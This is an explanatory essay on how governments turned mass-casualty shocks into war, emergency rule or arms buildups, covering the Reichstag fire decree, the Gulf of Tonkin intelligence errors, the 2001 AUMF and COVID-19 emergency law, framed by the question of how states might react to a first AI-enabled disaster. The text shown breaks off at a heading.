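# How states have responded to mass-casualty shocks with war, emergency rule and arms buildups, and what this suggests about a first AI disaster

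## What is a mass-casualty shock, and how can a state escalate after one?

After a sudden attack, accident or outbreak of disease, a government normally rescues and treats people, repairs the damage and prosecutes anyone who is to blame. Some governments have gone much further. In February 1933 the German government suspended basic constitutional rights one day after a fire gutted the parliament building in Berlin. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the first open American air strikes on North Vietnam within hours of a reported attack on two US destroyers. The US Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments used emergency laws to restrict movement and assembly. Writers on artificial intelligence now draw on these episodes when they ask how states would react to a first disaster in which an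 AI system played a central part.

A shock, in all these cases, is a sudden event, real or reported, that a government treats as a grave threat and that changes what is politically possible. Reported events count because a government can act on an event that never took place. A mass-casualty event kills or injures many people in a short time. There is no agreed threshold for "many", so a count of such events means little unless it states the threshold used. A mass-casualty shock is an event that meets both definitions. A fire in an empty building can be a shock without causing any casualties, and a flood can kill hundreds of people without changing politics much.

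Political scientists use a similar concept, the "focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) draws on the disaster scholar Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get. Other schools of policy research use "external shock" more loosely, to include recessions and swings in public opinion. The narrower meaning suits the study of escalation better, because a slow change in opinion gives a government no particular moment to act.

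COVID-19 fits the definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that the pandemic was not sudden, surprising to experts or confined to one place, but *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a "prime example" of a focusing event. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since DeLeo and colleagues accept that a fast-moving epidemic, such as the Ebola outbreak of 2014, can reach the government agenda much as a disaster does. The pandemic still belongs in the comparison because so many governments took exceptional powers at about the same time.

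An AI-enabled mass-casualty event is one in which an AI system gave the attacker essential help or was itself the cause. Examples would be an attack with a weapon the attacker could not have built without a model's help, or mass deaths caused by a system's own actions. In either case, investigators would have to establish who or what caused the attack or accident, which is known as attribution.

### War, emergency rule and arms buildups

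A state escalates when it goes beyond relief, repair and prosecution to war, emergency rule or an arms buildup. Distinguishing these outcomes is useful because they endanger different people and need different laws.

In a war, a state uses armed force against another state or an organised group, usually abroad. The US Congress can authorise this through an Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), a law that permits military action without a declaration of war. The AUMF of September 2001 covers the nations, organisations or persons that the president determines carried out or aided the 9/11 attacks, or harboured those who did. Congress had previously authorised force only against states, according to *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), a Congressional Research Service history of the law.

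Under emergency rule, a government uses powers over its own population that are reserved for crises, usually by setting aside ordinary rights or procedures. Most democratic constitutions provide for these emergency powers. *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from the intergovernmental democracy organization International IDEA, describes how they may allow a government to suspend some rights (though usually not all), concentrate decisions in the central executive and even delay elections. A government can also use them to direct supplies to a flooded region, so their existence is not in itself a sign of trouble. Whether they are cause for concern depends on how many rights they affect, how long they last and whether anyone outside the executive can end them.

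In an arms buildup, a state responds to the shock by rapidly expanding its weapons or forces. This can happen without any fighting, and much of the danger comes later, if rivals respond with buildups of their own.

One shock can lead to several of these outcomes, as 9/11 led to wars abroad and wider surveillance at home. Many shocks lead to none of them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which was a large reform but not an escalation. DeLeo and colleagues cite it as a case of an event producing lasting change. Calling a response an escalation does not imply that it was wrong, since a state may have good reason to fight an attacker or to close schools in an epidemic.

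### How fear can turn into policy

The political scientist John Kingdon supplied the best-known account in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out his model, in which the recognition of problems, the stock of ready-made proposals and the political mood develop more or less independently in any political system. Occasionally they come together and open a policy window, a brief period in which proposals that previously had no chance can pass. A crisis can open one. On this account, fear seldom produces new ideas and instead helps existing ones win a majority. The Tonkin case fits the model closely. Johnson's advisers had drafted the resolution months before he sent it to Congress on 5 August 1964, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* recounts.

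However, crises do not automatically open policy windows. Birkland found, in work that Signé summarises, that the effect depends on whether the public already cares about the issue, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Even when a window opens, some proposals fail. On 12 September 2001 the White House asked Congress for authority, with no time limit, to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Key legislators objected, and according to the Congressional Research Service the final text left that authority out. For this sort of reason, later scholars have split Kingdon's window into two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted despite vetoes and the balance of party strength.

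The rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for a leader after an international crisis or attack. It could turn fear into policy by making opposition politically risky, since few legislators want to vote against a president whom the public has just rallied behind. The Senate passed the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Those margins are consistent with legislators being afraid to dissent, but also with legislators simply agreeing. Leaders also can't count on a rally. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) studied 46 militarised disputes between states and found that support for leaders fell on average.

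Emergency powers work mainly through speed, letting the executive act while people are still frightened and before a legislature has debated or a court has heard evidence. The standard remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters must then assemble a majority to keep the measure, whereas otherwise opponents would need one to repeal it. The clause can also make a drastic measure easier to pass, because doubters can tell themselves that it is temporary. U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) contains no sunset clause, and the official text carries a note that Congress has not amended it. A time limit also works only if the legislature enforces it. The German Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit.

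The ratchet effect is the claim that government powers grow in a crisis and do not shrink fully back once the fear has passed. The economic historian Robert Higgs made the argument in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, about the US federal government in the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. Econlib, an economics website, summarizes his case as being that taxes, spending and regulation rose in each crisis and fell when it ended, but never to where they had been before. The claim already allows for a partial decline after a crisis, so only a full return to the earlier level would refute it.

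*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that governments keep the powers they gain in a crisis because opportunists inside and outside government pursue their own aims at each phase of it. If that is right, fear starts the expansion of power and self-interest sustains it, because a temporary measure acquires a budget, staff and beneficiaries who would lose from its repeal. Higgs based his theory on the size and reach of one country's government, though, so applying it to detention powers in Germany or lockdowns in a pandemic requires further argument.

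### Four cases compared

The table lists each triggering event's death toll and the speed and type of the response. For the Gulf of Tonkin, it counts days from 4 August 1964, the date of the reported second attack.

| Shock | Date | Deaths in the triggering event | Days until the first major legal or military act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag fire | 27 February 1933 | None | 1 (emergency decree) | Emergency rule, then dictatorship |
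| Gulf of Tonkin | 2 and 4 August 1964 | 4 North Vietnamese sailors on 2 August; none on 4 August | 0 (air strikes ordered); 3 (Congress passes the resolution) | War |
| 9/11 | 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | 3 (Congress passes the AUMF); 7 (president signs it) | War, and wider surveillance |
| COVID-19 | From late 2019 | More than 2 million worldwide by early 2021 | No single figure: slow onset, and each country acted on its own date | Emergency rule in many countries; no war |

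The Reichstag fire killed nobody, but the response to it changed the country's political system more completely than any other response in the table. The decree of 28 February 1933 suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice" (*Reichstag Fire Decree*, 1933, translated in German History in Documents and Images). The suspended rights included personal liberty, free expression, assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the decree as a permanent feature of the Nazi police state.

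A clash took place in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August, but no American died in it. The reported attack of 4 August, which prompted the air strikes and the resolution, did not happen. Washington's belief in it rested heavily on signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Decades later, the National Security Agency historian Hanyok re-examined the intercepts and concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that North Vietnam's navy had spent that night salvaging two boats damaged in the earlier fight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tonkin Gulf Crisis*, carrier aircraft destroyed an oil depot and damaged or sank about 30 vessels on 5 August, and large American forces followed in early 1965. By the time Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, the war had killed 40,000 American service members and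 hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese, by the Council on Foreign Relations' figures.

By contrast, COVID-19 had killed more than 600 times as many people as 9/11 by early 2021, yet no government went to war over it. States did take emergency measures on a large scale, and *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021) is a global study of them.

The death toll alone therefore cannot explain the response. If it could, the fire and the phantom attack would have led to very little, and the pandemic to the most violent reaction of all. Deaths still matter. DeLeo and colleagues count severity among the conditions that give an event political force, along with its suddenness, how people frame it and existing institutions. Nearly 3,000 dead must have made restraint harder to defend in September 2001. But the harm an event does should be measured separately from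 the use a government makes of it. A small AI-enabled attack could bring a very large response, and a terrible one could end in an inquiry and new safety rules.

One clear difference between the cases is whether the government had an enemy to blame. A war needs an enemy, and a virus is a poor one. In 1933, 1964 and 2001, the government almost at once blamed the Communists, North Vietnam and the network around Osama bin Laden, respectively. The 2001 accusation was right. In 1964, North Vietnam had made no attack that night. In 1933, a German court acquitted the four Communists tried for the fire and convicted only the Dutchman whom police had found in the building, but the acquittals came almost ten months after the decree. In the first days, a government may need an accusation more than it needs proof, though four cases are far too few to establish this.

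### The trouble with famous cases

A deeper problem with the table is that it makes escalation look like the normal result, and more detail about the four cases cannot fix this. People remember these shocks largely because of what governments did next. If Hindenburg, the German president, had refused to sign the decree, the Reichstag fire might now be little known. A list of famous shocks is therefore close to a list of shocks that escalated.

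Suppose that a hundred shocks occur and five of them lead to war or emergency rule. A historian who studies only those five will find escalation every time, although the true rate, or base rate, is one in twenty. The base rate is how often an outcome follows among all comparable cases, including those that get little study. There are probably many such cases. DeLeo and colleagues report that most disasters bring a burst of attention, but that many fail to set off the mobilisation that changes a government's agenda. School shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the agenda but do not often lead to new policy.

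The same problem affects explanations of escalation. In three of the four cases the government acted within three days, but this doesn't show that haste causes escalation, because governments may act just as quickly after shocks that don't lead to it. Only a comparison with those shocks could show whether haste matters. The famous cases are still the best evidence on how escalation proceeds, because historians have the drafts, intercepts and votes. Estimating how likely it is also requires studying the attacks, false alarms and epidemics after which a government did little more than clean up.

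## How did the Reichstag fire lead to dictatorship in less than a month?

When the Reichstag burned on 27 February 1933, Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks. Most of his ministers came from outside the Nazi Party, and he could issue emergency decrees only if President Paul von Hindenburg signed them. Twenty-four days later, parliament gave his cabinet the power to make laws on its own. The government could move so fast because the legal tools, the police and the practice of ruling by decree were already in place, and the fire gave it a reason to use them all at once.

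### Article 48 and the years before the fire

The legal basis was Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919. If public safety and order were seriously threatened, the president could take whatever measures were necessary to restore them, using the army if need be. He could also temporarily suspend seven listed basic rights. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign the measures, and a majority of the Reichstag could revoke them. A further law was meant to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one, partly because President Hindenburg opposed any limit on his powers.

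Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president and a Social Democrat, used Article 48 136 times against uprisings and economic crises. Under Hindenburg, it became a substitute for ordinary legislation. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and only 5 in 1932, while emergency decrees rose from 5 to 60.

Much of the wording of the Hitler government's fire decree also went back to a model that the justice ministry drew up in 1919, according to *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000), the main scholarly study of the decree. The model suspended all seven rights in a single clause, gave the army executive power and raised the penalties for a list of crimes. By 1921 Ebert had signed more than a dozen such decrees, mostly against radical left-wing unrest, and each covered only part of the country. In September 1923 he signed one for all of Germany, which lasted five months.

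Control of the police mattered as much as the law. Germany was a federation whose states ran the police. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen deposed the government of Prussia, by far the largest state, and put its police under national control. Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest associates, gained control of that force when he took charge of the Prussian interior ministry. In February 1933 he enrolled the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary wing, as auxiliary police.

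An election was due on 5 March, and the opposition was already campaigning under a decree of 4 February that allowed the authorities to ban newspapers and public meetings. Papen's officials had drafted most of the decree the previous November, during a transport strike in Berlin, and then shelved it.

### From the fire to the decree

Shortly after nine in the evening on 27 February, passers-by heard breaking glass and then saw flames inside the Reichstag, according to historian Richard Evans's 2014 essay *The Conspiracists*. Firefighters could not save the debating chamber. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch stonemason and former Communist, inside the building with firelighters. Hitler, Göring, propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels and interior minister Wilhelm Frick hurried to the scene and declared the fire a Communist plot.

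By about eleven o'clock they had ordered the arrest of all Communist deputies and party officials and a ban on all Communist newspapers. The police at first relied on the decree of 4 February. An official named Ludwig Grauert claimed in 1957 that later that night, at the Prussian interior ministry, he had proposed a new emergency decree against arson and terrorism. Raithel and Strenge think he wanted a legal basis for arrests that Hitler's circle had already ordered.

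The cabinet met at about eleven the next morning. Göring described plans for terrorism that police had supposedly found at the Communist Party's headquarters. Frick then presented his draft. He explained that he had first thought of extending the 4 February decree but had instead followed one that Papen's government used in Berlin in July 1932.

The conservative ministers' recorded objections concerned only the clause on taking over state governments. Papen, now vice-chancellor, warned that it would provoke the southern states. In the afternoon he suggested that the president should decide when to use the power, saying that Bavaria might otherwise proclaim its crown prince king. He then dropped this proposal and asked only that the power go to the "Reich government" instead of the interior minister. Frick, the interior minister, agreed, which conceded very little because Hitler led the Reich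 government.

Hindenburg signed the decree that evening. In a telegram, he assured Bavaria's worried premier that he intended only a special decree against Communist activities, not a nationwide state of emergency.

### What the decree allowed

The decree's first section suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48, which protected liberty, speech, assembly, association, private communication, the home and property. Police could now hold people without charge in what the government called protective custody. They could search homes, tap telephones and close newspapers beyond the usual legal limits.

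UPI's *Germany gets martial law, constitutional safeguards suspended* (1933) reported that the restrictions would last "until Communism no longer is a menace". The decree set no such condition. Its preamble named Communist violence as the target, but its clause suspending rights applied "until further notice". The decree was also soon used beyond its stated purpose. Raithel and Strenge report that officials used it against church groups and even opponents of vaccination.

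The second section let the Reich government "temporarily" take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order, and the government decided whether a state had failed. This was the main change from earlier decrees. Those that did not involve the army had applied to particular regions and worked through appointed commissioners. Now the cabinet could intervene anywhere in Germany, and it did not need the army because it already controlled the Prussian police.

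The decree also raised the penalty from life imprisonment to death for high treason, arson, poisoning, causing explosions or floods, and damaging railways. Courts could impose death for plotting to kill the president or a minister, for serious rioting with weapons, and for taking political hostages (German History in Documents and Images, *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*).

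Historians have disagreed about how sharply the decree broke with the past. It left out the protections of a 1916 law, which required a judge to hear a detainee by the day after arrest and guaranteed access to a lawyer. Arnold Brecht, a former official who had helped draft emergency decrees under Ebert, wrote that Ebert's decrees had always kept these protections. Raithel and Strenge show that he was mistaken, because Ebert's nationwide decree of 1923 omitted them for three months. Papen's Berlin decree of 1932 also omitted them.

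The decree probably looked less dangerous because it resembled earlier ones. Several newspapers compared it to the emergency of 1923, which had ended. The liberal *Frankfurter Zeitung* read the clause on the states as mainly a warning. It also saw the absence of special courts as a sign that independent judges would still restrain the police, but the government created special courts three weeks later.

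The Reichstag had the power to revoke the decree, but Hindenburg had dissolved parliament on 1 February, so it was not sitting during the decisive first weeks. The power had been weak even when parliament was sitting. In July 1930 the Reichstag revoked an emergency decree by 236 votes to 221, and Hindenburg responded by dissolving parliament. After the March 1933 election, the governing parties had a majority and did not want to revoke the decree. Once the Enabling Act passed, the cabinet could legislate without parliament even if the Reichstag opposed the decree.

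### From the election to the Enabling Act

In the days before the vote, police and the SA arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats, while the Nazis campaigned freely. On 3 March, the Prussian interior ministry told its police to also act against anyone who supported the Communists' aims, even indirectly.

Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent of the vote on 5 March and needed their nationalist coalition partner for a majority. It is hard to tell whether the decree helped them at the polls. The election was barely free, but Raithel and Strenge note that the brutality may have put some voters off.

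The decree's importance became clearer after the election. SA units put pressure on the states that the Nazis did not yet govern, and the national government cited the resulting disorder, or the threat of it, to use the power the decree had given it over those states. It forced out their governments, sent in commissioners and then installed Nazi ministers. It did this in Bavaria too, although Hindenburg had sent the state's premier a reassuring telegram.

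The decree of 28 February gave the cabinet vast police powers, but Hitler still faced one important limit because new emergency decrees required President Hindenburg's signature. On 7 March Frick told the cabinet that van der Lubbe must hang at once, according to the minutes in German History in Documents and Images' *Kabinettsbesprechung über eine Gesetzesänderung nach dem Reichstagsbrand*. But arson had not carried the death penalty on the night of the fire, and Hindenburg would not agree to a decree that changed the punishment retroactively.

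The Enabling Act removed that obstacle by letting the cabinet make laws without parliament or the president, including laws that departed from the constitution. Within a week of its passage, the cabinet had applied the death penalty to arson committed since 31 January, and Van der Lubbe was guillotined in January 1934.

Because the Enabling Act changed the constitution, two-thirds of the Reichstag's members had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. The deputies met on 23 March in the Kroll Opera House, with SA men inside and outside the chamber. All 81 Communists were missing, as were 26 Social Democrats, who were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Göring, who presided, left the Communists out when he calculated the quorum. The Catholic Centre Party voted in favour after Hitler promised to respect Catholic schools and civil liberties. Its leader had not yet received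 the promises in writing when he spoke, and he never did. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

The arrests and absences took away the Centre's veto before it had to choose how to vote. In a full house of 647 deputies, the Act would have needed 432 votes, so the Centre could have blocked it by voting against. With 538 deputies voting, 359 votes were enough, and the other parties supplied 372 without the Centre. The Act received 444 votes, which would have been enough even in a full house, so the arrests and absences did not decide the result by themselves.

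The government needed both the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet write laws, and the fire decree, which let the police ignore people's rights. Evans writes that by the summer of 1933 the regime had sent more than 100,000 opponents to concentration camps. He also says the government periodically renewed the decree's powers until 1945, but the decree had no end date and so required no renewal.

### Who set the fire?

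Nobody has established that the Communist Party had any part in the fire. The German supreme court acquitted the four Communists on trial but still insisted that the fire was a Communist plot, as German History in Documents and Images' *Before the Reich Court in Leipzig* records. People still dispute whether van der Lubbe acted alone or a Nazi team used him.

In 1933, Communist exiles published a book alleging that the Nazis had set the fire, with stormtroopers entering through a tunnel from Göring's residence. Many historians accepted some version of this until 1959, when Fritz Tobias, an official in the West German state of Lower Saxony, began to publish his research. Tobias argued that van der Lubbe had acted alone and that the fire had surprised Hitler. The historian Hans Mommsen backed him in 1964, and most other historians followed.

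In his 2014 book *Burning the Reichstag*, the American historian Benjamin Carter Hett reopened the question of whether van der Lubbe acted alone. His main physical argument is that van der Lubbe could not have set the chamber ablaze with simple firelighters in less than twenty minutes. Citing fire experts from 1933 and from the 1970s onwards, Hett argues that somebody must have used a flammable liquid. He suspects an SA unit trained in arson. In a sympathetic review, *The Reichstag Fire and the Politics of History*, Nathans (2017) calls the evidence against this unit strong but circumstantial.

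Evans replied that investigators had found no trace of flammable liquid or containers. He accepts the explanation that the chamber's curtains caught fire and a build-up of hot gases then ignited explosively. He thinks the experts of 1933 had a reason to find several culprits, because denying a conspiracy would have endangered them. He also cites the journalist Sven Felix Kellerhoff, who in 2008 disputed the theory that the arsonists came through the tunnel, pointing out that witnesses heard a window break just before the fire.

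The behaviour of van der Lubbe and the Nazis also supports Evans's view. Van der Lubbe had already tried to burn other public buildings, and he maintained throughout lengthy interrogation that he had acted alone. The Nazis planted no evidence of a Communist conspiracy in the Reichstag, whereas they left bodies in Polish uniforms when they staged a border attack in 1939. Goebbels recorded far worse crimes in his diary but never mentioned planning this one.

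Hett's answer, in History News Network's *Are Historians Too Credulous of the Single Culprit Explanation*, weakens the point about flammable liquid. The chemist whose tests found no petroleum had examined carpet from a room other than the main chamber. In a 1956 letter, he wrote that in 1933 he had considered the fire a carefully prepared arson with a liquid accelerant. Tobias had the letter but never published it.

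Hett also attacks Tobias's motives. *Spies and the burning Reichstag* (Hett, 2014) raised the possibility that Tobias, who worked in domestic intelligence, had been writing on official orders. A memorandum Tobias wrote in 1963 later supported this. It describes research that began partly as a defence of a former Nazi policeman who had investigated the fire and by then held a senior post in Lower Saxony. However, Nathans finds that Hett has not proved his more serious charge, that Tobias blackmailed the director of a leading history institute into supporting him.

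These discoveries make Tobias much less trustworthy, but they do not show that anyone else was in the chamber. An affidavit that a former SA man, Hans-Martin Lennings, gave in 1955 came to light in 2019. According to junge Welt (2023), it says that he and two comrades were ordered to collect van der Lubbe from an SA building and drive him to the Reichstag. If true, this would refute the lone-arsonist theory. The Jewish Independent (2019) reported that a court in Hanover had confirmed the affidavit was genuine. That does not establish that his account is accurate, and Lennings was describing events 22 years earlier.

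Researchers also hoped to learn from van der Lubbe's body whether his captors had drugged him, as some suspected because he had seemed so drowsy at his trial. They exhumed remains in January 2023 and identified them as his. Toxicologists found no sign of drugs, but the remains were too decomposed to settle the matter, according to Wikiwand's *Marinus van der Lubbe*. Even a positive result would not have shown who lit the fire.

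Ian Kershaw, a leading biographer of Hitler, once accepted the lone-arsonist theory. flyingpenguin's *Scientific Discovery Forces Historians to Rethink 1933 Reichstag Fire* quotes him as saying he has become "more open-minded", but that "the alternative scenario has yet to be established". That seems fair. Van der Lubbe's guilt is well supported, but it is less certain than it looked in 1964 that he acted alone, and nobody has proved who might have helped him. DW's *Legal Ruling* (2008) reports that the German federal prosecutor overturned his conviction in 2008, but that did not identify another culprit.

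### How much depends on the culprit?

If a Nazi team set the fire, the case is a warning about governments that stage their own emergencies, and the best protection would be an investigation that the government cannot control. If van der Lubbe acted alone, the warning applies more widely, because any government may face an attack it did not plan but can exploit. Who set the fire also affects how to classify the case, because a staged attack provides little evidence of how governments behave when an event surprises them.

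Whoever set the fire, Hitler's government used an untested accusation to obtain powers far broader than it needed to catch an arsonist. The ministers who might have resisted argued over only one clause of the decree, and the president signed it the same day.

It is harder to say how much the fire itself mattered. Evans believes the Nazis would have found another excuse to abolish civil liberties, but Raithel and Strenge found no evidence that the Nazis were planning a general state of emergency before 27 February. Both views could be right, since a government can want dictatorship without having chosen the method. If Evans is right, the fire explains the speed and timing of the takeover better than it explains why the takeover happened. The case is then weak evidence that a single shock can destroy a healthy democracy, but much better evidence of what a shock can do when the government already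 wants to escape limits on its power, controls most of the police and has an emergency clause with few working safeguards.

### What West Germany changed

The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, was written with this history in mind. It reduced the president to a largely ceremonial role and gave the office no equivalent of Article 48. To prevent the deadlock that had made rule by decree attractive, it also allows parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, so parties that agree only in opposing a government cannot vote it out.

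The Basic Law also protects certain principles, including human dignity and democracy, from any constitutional amendment, so a two-thirds majority could not lawfully repeat the Enabling Act. In 1968, West Germany added detailed rules for wartime emergencies. Parliament decides whether to declare a "state of defence", normally by a two-thirds vote, and nobody may dissolve parliament while the state of defence lasts.

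## How did an attack that did not happen in the Gulf of Tonkin widen the Vietnam War?

Unlike the Reichstag fire, the attack reported in the Gulf of Tonkin on the night of 4 August 1964 never happened. Two American destroyers spent about two hours firing at boats that were not there. Roughly eleven hours after they ceased fire, American aircraft took off to bomb North Vietnam.

### The covert raids and the clash of 2 August

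Early in 1964 the US Defense Department took charge of OPLAN 34A, a covert programme in which South Vietnamese commandos raided the North Vietnamese coast from fast boats. Americans planned the raids, trained the crews and supplied the equipment, but did not go on the raids. In the same waters the US Navy ran "Desoto" patrols, in which a destroyer carrying a van of interception equipment recorded North Vietnamese radio and radar signals. Hanyok found that different officers ran the two programmes and did not plan missions together, although the patrols gathered intelligence that the raiders could use. The North Vietnamese could see only that their islands came under fire and that an American warship then appeared nearby.

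On the night of 30 July, raiders fired on the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The destroyer *Maddox* arrived off the coast the next morning. On 2 August, National Security Agency (NSA) analysts warned American commands that the raids might make North Vietnam react more severely than usual to the patrol, but they did not send the warning to the *Maddox*. That afternoon, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer. The *Maddox* fired first, with three warning shots, though the Johnson administration always maintained that the North Vietnamese had. Shellfire and carrier aircraft damaged all three boats, and the only damage to the destroyer was a single bullet hole.

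Johnson chose not to retaliate. American stations had intercepted an order from naval headquarters in Haiphong not to fight by day, which suggested that Hanoi had lost control of its boats. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later testified that the attack might have been a miscalculation or a local commander's impulse, according to *Presidential Decisions The Gulf of Tonkin Attacks of August 1964*, an internal government history (Wright and Kraemer, 1968). Johnson did send a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, order the Navy to destroy any force that attacked again, and warn Hanoi of "grave consequences".

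The raids went on regardless. On the night of 3 August South Vietnamese boats shelled a radar station at Vinh Son, and Hanoi accused the two destroyers of taking part.

### The night of 4 August

Early the next evening, an American listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned the *Maddox* that the North Vietnamese might attack that night, so the crews were expecting torpedo boats when contacts appeared on their radar. There were thunderstorms and waves up to six feet high, and each ship had one important radar out of action. The contacts came from all directions, lasted a few sweeps and vanished. Sonar operators on the *Maddox* reported more than twenty torpedoes, and the *Turner Joy* fired over 300 rounds.

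Commander James Stockdale flew low over the ships for more than ninety minutes and saw no boats or wakes. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, worked out that the sonar had mostly picked up the noise of the destroyers' own propellers, reflected off their rudders in sharp turns.

Herrick's message of doubt reached Washington at 1:27 p.m. local time on 4 August. He wrote that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful", blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation "before any further action taken". Writers often leave out a message he sent about eighty minutes later, which the U.S. Naval Institute also prints. In it he said he was certain that the original ambush was genuine and that witnesses had seen lights pass close to the *Maddox*. Officials in Washington therefore had a commander who doubted most, but not all, of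 the battle.

### How Washington decided to strike

Johnson had begun planning a reprisal before he heard of any attack. In a telephone call that morning, transcribed in University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964*, McNamara told him that the *Maddox* was "allegedly to be attacked tonight". Johnson said he wanted targets picked out so that American forces could hit about three of them right after an attack. McNamara promised to have options ready by lunch. At lunch, at about the time Herrick's first message came in, Johnson and his closest advisers decided to retaliate.

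The doubts did slow them down. At about four o'clock McNamara asked Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp conceded that there was a slight possibility, and they agreed to hold the aircraft until he had definite evidence. An NSA translation of an intercepted North Vietnamese message then satisfied Sharp. The message seemed to be a report on the battle, and its sender claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Sharp told the Pentagon that this "pins it down better than anything so far".

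McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened. Two were sailors' reports of a searchlight and of lights on a boat's bridge. The other three depended on one intercept, a single translated page. Two of these were its reports that American aircraft had been fired on and that two boats had been lost, and the third was Sharp's own judgement, which the intercept had settled.

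The National Security Council met that evening. According to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*, US Information Agency head Carl Rowan asked whether they knew for a fact that the attack had happened. "We will know definitely in the morning," McNamara replied, adding that for now only highly classified information established it. CIA director John McCone did not question the attack, but told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively" to the raids on their islands. Nobody proposed waiting until morning. Johnson announced the strikes on television at 11:36 p.m. The North Vietnamese shot down two of the American planes, killing one pilot and capturing the other.

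### How the intercepts misled analysts

Hanyok traced the false report to two mistakes made hours apart. The warning from Phu Bai rested on part of a message that told three boats to get ready for "military operations" but named no target. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, and the boats were preparing for a tow. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same intercept as a refuelling instruction. They thought it was routine and gave it a low priority, and their reading went out two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

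Phu Bai corrected itself at almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, reporting that the torpedo boat it had named would need towing to port. That left the NSA with no known attackers. Its analysts then suggested that other boats had come from a base at Quang Khe. The boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculated that to reach the destroyers in time they would have had to travel at almost seventy miles an hour, about 58 percent above their top speed.

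The supposed battle report was a worse mistake, because somebody at NSA headquarters had combined two messages, which San Miguel had picked up four minutes apart, into one translation. In one message, probably about the fighting of 2 August, the North Vietnamese claimed to have damaged an enemy plane and lost two "comrades". In the other, they reported seeing aircraft fall into the sea, but they had probably seen American flares and star shells that night. The translation also changed the comrades to ships, although the Vietnamese words, *dong chi* and *tau*, are not alike.

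The timing should have raised suspicion too. The North Vietnamese had logged the message about the comrades barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Headquarters in Haiphong had probably sent it, after someone else had drafted, encrypted and transmitted the news to Haiphong, so the news probably originated at or before the start of the battle. The NSA translation left out when the message was logged and when it was intercepted, so readers in Washington, who received it after the shooting had ended, took it for an account of what had just happened.

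Fatigue explains part of this. A team of perhaps fewer than ten people was working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. The team was unsure which day the message about the comrades described and, in what Hanyok calls a mental coin toss, chose 4 August because the time of interception matched.

Hanyok's best evidence that there was no attack is the absence of the signals one would have produced. On 2 August, the listening stations intercepted North Vietnamese tracking reports, attack orders and messages between ships and shore. On 4 August, they picked up no attack orders and no radar from any boat during the supposed battle, although the attackers would have had to find two ships in the dark, more than a hundred miles from the North Vietnamese coast. Two days later, a North Vietnamese naval station sent a summary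 of the recent fighting that covered 2 August and the American air strikes but mentioned no battle on the 4th.

### How the error survived

The NSA could have withdrawn the claim within days, but on 6 August it issued a summary stating that the intercepts proved "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had attacked. Its evidence included the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". The original message, sent hours after the supposed battle, was an order about what a torpedo boat must do *when* it met the enemy.

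In October 1964 the NSA compiled a chronology of the crisis. Hanyok identified fifty-nine intelligence reports and translations relevant to 4 August, but the chronology used only six, all of which could be read as signs of aggression. His often-repeated finding that the agency left out nearly 90 percent of the evidence comes from this count. The omissions help explain why Congress took so long to learn the truth, because the NSA answered Senate inquiries in 1968 and 1975 with material from the chronology. They cannot explain the air strikes, which took place two months before it was compiled.

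Hanyok published his study in a classified journal in 2001. The agency released it in 2005, after *The New York Times* reported that senior officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a private research group that collects declassified records.

### The argument inside the NSA

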